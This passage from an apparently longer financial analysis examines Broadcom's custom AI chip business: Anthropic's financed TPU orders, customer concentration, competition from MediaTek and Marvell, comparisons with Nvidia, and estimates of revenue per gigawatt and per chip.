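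The financing probably makes Anthropic's orders more likely to turn into revenue, because the money to buy the chips is in place. But it also makes the orders weaker evidence that Anthropic can afford the chips itself. Thuener said the platform is meant to cover the gap between the AI labs' current cash flow and their upfront costs. The $35 billion appears to pay for the Ironwood chips that Anthropic is installing in 2026, the same product and year as its orders in the December backlog. If so, a large part of that backlog came from a customer that needed outside money to buy the chips.

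Thuener argued that the outside investors assess the risk for themselves. This is only partly reassuring for the senior notes, because those lenders are relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. The 8.5% on the junior notes better reflects how investors see Anthropic without that support. 张 also cites a Financial Times report that some bidders could not see Anthropic's financial data before it filed to go public.

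The guarantee moves some of the risk to a later date. With an ordinary order, Broadcom's main risk is that the customer cancels before delivery, which would lower its revenue. With the guarantee, Broadcom may record the sale and then face a loss years later. That would most likely happen if demand for AI computing fell sharply, since Anthropic would then struggle to pay and used chips would sell for little. Broadcom's other customers would probably be ordering less at the same time.

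Tan said the other four XPU customers can pay for their own chips. But he expects Anthropic and OpenAI to be the two largest in fiscal 2028, which means much of the $230 billion outlook depends on two customers that may need help paying. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked in September whether the platform would finance most of their fiscal 2028 purchases. Thuener said Broadcom would decide case by case. Tan expected Anthropic's credit to change once it sold shares to the public, and said he had less clarity about OpenAI.

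## What the orders show about custom chips and computing capacity

### Why Tan expects XPUs to spread

Tan's case for custom chips depends on a small group of very large buyers. On the September 2026 call, he said most demand for AI computing comes from the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and that all of them are using more XPUs. In June, Edward Snyder of Charter Equity Research had asked whether ordinary businesses would bring a second wave of demand. According to MarketBeat's transcript, Tan replied that businesses mostly send their requests to models run by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so their spending adds to chip demand at the same few firms. He thought few businesses would buy accelerators and write the software to run them.

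This concentration suits custom chips, because designing one costs about the same no matter how many the customer buys. A company that needs a million accelerators can spread that cost across all of them, and may be able to afford several designs. Tan said in December 2025 that customers were developing separate chips for training and for inference (running a finished model) at the same time. They were also varying the amount of memory to suit different stages of inference, such as reading a prompt and writing the answer.

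Customers have kept investing since then. Broadcom plans to deliver three generations of Meta's accelerator, MTIA, by the end of 2027. OpenAI's second chip is close to tape-out and its third is in development, although the first only began shipping in the summer of 2026. The third design suggests that OpenAI does not see the first as an experiment. But a design program costs far less than the chips, so it is weak evidence of how many OpenAI will buy.

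Tan also claims that Jalapeño outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs on inference and runs advanced models at half the cost of a GPU. CRN quotes him calling it "comparable to Vera Rubin GPUs", Nvidia's newer generation, on OpenAI's workloads. These are a seller's claims about a chip designed for those workloads. They make it plausible that OpenAI will keep buying Jalapeño, but are weaker evidence of how useful it would be to other buyers.

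The orders do not establish that the big developers will move most of their computing to XPUs. Tan has not said what share of any customer's computing runs on them, and OpenAI has separate agreements with Nvidia and AMD. In September, Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI often rely on cloud companies for buildings and power, and that some of these companies have ties to Nvidia. He asked how much control the two labs had over which chips went into those buildings. Tan agreed that the labs depend on outside cloud services for now, but he expects them to run their own data centers eventually, and part of his forecast depends on that change.

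### Six customers and one dominant chip family

Broadcom had three XPU customers in the summer of 2025 and six by June 2026. Two of the newer customers account for most of the planned growth.

| Customer | Chip | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | 1 gigawatt | 5 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, then its successor | Not given | 1.3 gigawatts | More than 5 gigawatts |
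| Meta | MTIA | Part of 3 gigawatts through 2028 | Part of the same 3 | Part of the same 3 |
| Google | TPU | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Two unnamed customers | Their own XPUs | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up Tan's plans on the September call and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI make up roughly 63% of the 2027 total and 75% of the 2028 total. Tan expects Anthropic to be the largest XPU customer in 2027, ahead of Google, which has been developing TPUs for a decade.

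Subtracting the capacity planned for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta from the 30 gigawatts gives a rough estimate of what remains for Google and the two unnamed customers, about 6 gigawatts over two years. At the average revenue per gigawatt that Broadcom's outlook implies, that is worth around $33 billion a year. This is consistent with Tan's statement that he plans to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs to Google annually.

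The smaller customers have committed much less. By June 2026, the two unnamed companies had placed orders worth $6 billion in total. Meta had ordered the first of its 3 gigawatts.

Anthropic's place at the top complicates Tan's account of why companies adopt custom chips, because Anthropic buys Google's design instead of developing its own. Its 5 gigawatts for 2027 are TPU 8i chips, the successor to Ironwood. Google is buying the same chip, so one chip family makes up more than half of Broadcom's planned XPU capacity for 2027. XPU growth over this period is therefore largely TPU growth, and much less a sign that many companies have succeeded with their own chips.

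### What outside sales of TPUs replace

Google once kept TPUs for its own work and for renting out through its cloud. Selling them to other AI developers makes them more like GPUs, which anyone can buy. Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked in December 2025 whether TPUs would replace XPUs that the buyers might otherwise have designed with Broadcom.

Tan thought TPUs mostly replaced GPUs. In AlphaStreet's transcript, he calls switching from GPUs to TPUs "a transactional move". He describes developing an accelerator as a long-term strategic decision that a company would not drop just because TPUs had become available. He added that two other customers preferred to "control their own destiny" with their own chips.

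Later events mostly support Tan's distinction. Meta and OpenAI went ahead with their own accelerators after Google began selling TPUs more widely. Anthropic is a less clear case because some of its TPUs may be doing work that would otherwise have gone to Amazon's Trainium, another custom chip it uses. A ready-made TPU also gives a company less reason to start designing a chip, and that effect would not show up as a canceled project. Tan's distinction is therefore more convincing for companies that already have a chip program than for those still deciding whether to start one.

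If he is right, the orders are better evidence of which chips companies are buying than of how much computing capacity they are adding. Power and data center space are scarce, and a site filled with TPUs has no room for the GPUs that might have gone there instead.

### Customer-owned tooling and Google's other partners

Investors have worried more that customers will keep their custom chips but need Broadcom less. Under customer-owned tooling, a customer does most of the chip design itself and buys fewer services from a partner. In December 2025, Arya asked about this arrangement and about how much business Broadcom would keep from its largest customer.

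Tan called the idea "an overblown hypothesis". He argued that chip technology keeps changing and that a customer's in-house chip has to compete with new GPUs from companies that do nothing else. In his view, an AI developer should put its resources into building better models, where it also faces competition, and leave the difficult silicon work to Broadcom.

A customer can also reduce its dependence on Broadcom by hiring another chip company, and Google has done so. In April 2026, Broadcom announced a long-term agreement to develop and supply several generations of TPUs and networking parts for Google. In June, Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis asked whether the agreement guaranteed Broadcom a fixed amount or a share of the business. Broadcom CEO Hock Tan said Google had committed to "a very substantial dollar amount", but that he fully expected "some diversity of sources". Broadcom's share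 of Google's orders could therefore fall even if its sales to Google grow.

MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, is working on the TPU 8t. Tan said in September that work on the 8t had started before work on Broadcom's 8i, but the 8i was shipping first, which he presented as proof of how hard such chips are to make. Google has also turned to Marvell, an American competitor of Broadcom. Broadcom's shares fell about 4% on August 19 after Marvell and Google announced a deal to develop custom AI chips, according to StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026).

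Broadcom's lead in delivery may not have protected its volumes. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, reported in November that Google had cut its 2027 plans for Broadcom's 8i series by about a million chips, or around 20%, with most of the cut in the more expensive version. Google also expected to take more of MediaTek's 8t but had not settled the details, according to Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). Kuo linked the change to Google's decision to give research on its most advanced models priority for computing power.

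This is one analyst's survey of the supply chain, and Broadcom has not reported results since. Demand for fiscal 2027 exceeded Broadcom's planned shipments, so other buyers might take up some of the capacity. Still, a cut of this size would weaken Tan's December position. Even if he is right that Google will not design everything itself, Broadcom could lose part of the work to MediaTek and Marvell. Such a loss would make little difference to custom chips as a whole, since Google would still be using TPUs.

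### Custom chips compared with GPUs

Nvidia remains much larger than Broadcom's AI business. Its latest quarterly revenue, most of it from data centers, was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for roughly the same three months. Broadcom's AI revenue would grow faster, at 236%, but the increase would be about $15 billion, compared with about $59 billion for Nvidia. Broadcom's AI revenue would rise from about 10% to 16% of the combined total of its AI revenue and Nvidia's revenue.

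Even 16% overstates XPUs' share in one respect, because Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking. Networking was almost 40% of AI revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2026. Tan attributed this partly to large sales for clusters that do not use XPUs and said a normal share would be closer to 30%. The share fell to 27% the next quarter. But Broadcom's figures also leave out custom chips made with other partners, including the TPU 8t.

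Broadcom looks larger relative to Nvidia when the two are compared by electrical power instead of revenue. Rasgon calculated that Broadcom's plans imply $11 billion to $12 billion of revenue per gigawatt, and said competitors had suggested something like $40 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's quarterly revenue represents about 2.9 gigawatts. Broadcom's $21.7 billion represents 1.1 gigawatts at $20 billion per gigawatt, or 1.9 at $11.5 billion. That would give Broadcom 27% to 39% of the two companies' combined gigawatts, about twice its share of their revenue. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a company selling cheaper chips can have a much smaller share of sales than of data center capacity.

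Counting chips gives a different share, because one large accelerator can draw as much power as several small ones. Comparing computing capacity also requires knowing how many calculations each chip performs per watt, which varies with the workload. If Tan is right about efficiency, XPUs account for a larger share of useful computing than of electrical power. In September, SiliconANGLE still described Nvidia's GPUs as running most AI workloads, which is consistent with both the revenue and power estimates.

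### From dollars to gigawatts

Analysts had been assuming $15 billion to $20 billion of Broadcom revenue per gigawatt, a range that Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen attributed to Broadcom's own earlier remarks. Dividing the $73 billion AI backlog by these figures gives 3.7 to 4.9 gigawatts.

The estimate from those prices is probably too high. Anthropic's $21 billion of rack orders corresponded to only about 1 gigawatt because the racks included many parts from other companies. Counting Anthropic's orders separately lowers the total to 3.6 to 4.5 gigawatts. The backlog also contained about $20 billion of products other than XPUs, some of them for GPU clusters. If half of that amount was for GPU clusters, the estimate falls to 3.1 to 3.8 gigawatts.

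Broadcom's later outlook points in the other direction, because it implies a much lower price per gigawatt.

| Basis | Amount | Capacity | Amount per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' earlier range | – | – | $15–20 billion |
| Anthropic's 2025 rack orders | $21 billion | About 1 gigawatt | About $21 billion |
| First financing for Anthropic | $35 billion | About 1 gigawatt | About $35 billion |
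| Outlook for fiscal 2027 | $115 billion | About 10 gigawatts | $11.5 billion |
| Outlook for fiscal 2027 and 2028 | $345 billion | About 30 gigawatts | $11.5 billion |
| Tan's range in September 2026 | – | – | $20–30 billion |

On the September call, Tan gave two answers about revenue per gigawatt that are hard to reconcile. When Rasgon presented his figure of $11 billion to $12 billion, Tan said that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU and told him, "you made my point exactly." Later, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how the figure would change with new chips. According to Statementdog's transcript, Tan said that it was $20 billion to $30 billion and should stay there. He reasoned that newer chips cost more but also draw more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. In June he had told one analyst that revenue per gigawatt was "relatively stable" and another that it would increase.

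He mainly attributed the low figure to timing. Customers want the 30 gigawatts and could install them if their sites were ready, but Broadcom assumed that "somewhat less" would go into production over the two fiscal years. At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, however, $345 billion pays for only 12 to 17 gigawatts, around half of the plan. That shortfall is much larger than a modest allowance for delays. At the older price of $15 billion to $20 billion, Broadcom would ship 17 to 23 gigawatts, which fits his explanation better.

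The fiscal calendar explains a little more, because fiscal 2028 ends in late October and the outlook excludes deployments in the last two months of calendar 2028. If customers installed the 20 gigawatts evenly over the year, excluding the 3.3 gigawatts from those months would raise the average to about $13 billion per gigawatt. Reaching $15 billion would require about a third of the year's capacity to arrive in November and December. Chips also ship before customers install them, so Broadcom's fiscal 2028 revenue should already include many of the chips installed in late 2028.

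Broadcom's figures probably differ because they do not all cover the same equipment. Anthropic's old rack price falls within Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, so he may have meant complete systems. Broadcom now sells only chips, which should bring in less per gigawatt. At $11.5 billion per gigawatt for everything except Anthropic's racks, the $73 billion backlog would represent about 5.5 gigawatts. A reasonable range for the whole backlog is therefore 3 to 6 gigawatts, which is too wide to be much use for tracking growth.

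The same problem affects the claim that XPUs cost half as much as GPUs. Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt is under a third of the $40 billion that Rasgon mentioned, but a customer also needs racks, processors, memory and other parts that Broadcom does not sell. The financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt was $35 billion. If most of that paid for hardware, Anthropic saved much less than half compared with buying GPUs.

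### From gigawatts to chips

Google's specifications for Ironwood allow a more direct conversion. A full pod, the largest group of Ironwood chips that work as a single machine, has 9,216 chips and draws nearly 10 megawatts. Google rates it at 42.5 exaflops, or 42.5 billion billion calculations a second, using 8-bit numbers. One gigawatt could power about 100 pods, with some 920,000 chips and a combined peak of about 4,250 exaflops. For that many chips, Anthropic's $21 billion would come to roughly $23,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the rack.

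These are upper estimates. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and other equipment in the building, it can power fewer chips. Real workloads also run below the peak rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Kuo's survey provides an independent check. If a million chips are about 20% of the 8i series planned for 2027, the total is around 5 million. At Ironwood's power of about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, those chips would draw 5.4 gigawatts. Anthropic alone plans to install 5 gigawatts of the 8i that year, which would leave very little for Google. The 8i probably draws more power than Ironwood, in line with what Tan said about newer chips, or some of Anthropic's chips will arrive after 2027. Either way, Google's reported cut amounts to at least a gigawatt, about a tenth of what Broadcom planned to ship to all its customers in 2027.

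### Shipped chips and running chips

Broadcom records revenue when it ships products, so its sales run ahead of the computing capacity in operation. Data centers take a long time to build, and Tan said in September that Broadcom checks what land, power and buildings a customer has before it believes a request. Customers also have to find their own memory for the servers, and Tan said that any of these could become the bottleneck at different times.

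He therefore kept the shipment forecast separate from the deployment forecast. According to CRN, he had "a pretty high degree of confidence" that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years, but said that this "doesn't necessarily mean all 30 gigawatts need to have been deployed within that period."

The delay between delivering chips and running them can be substantial even when a program is on schedule. Broadcom shipped its first Jalapeño chips between May and August 2026, while OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts are planned for 2027. The December 2025 backlog was due for delivery by about the middle of 2027, so some of its chips may not be running until late that year or later.
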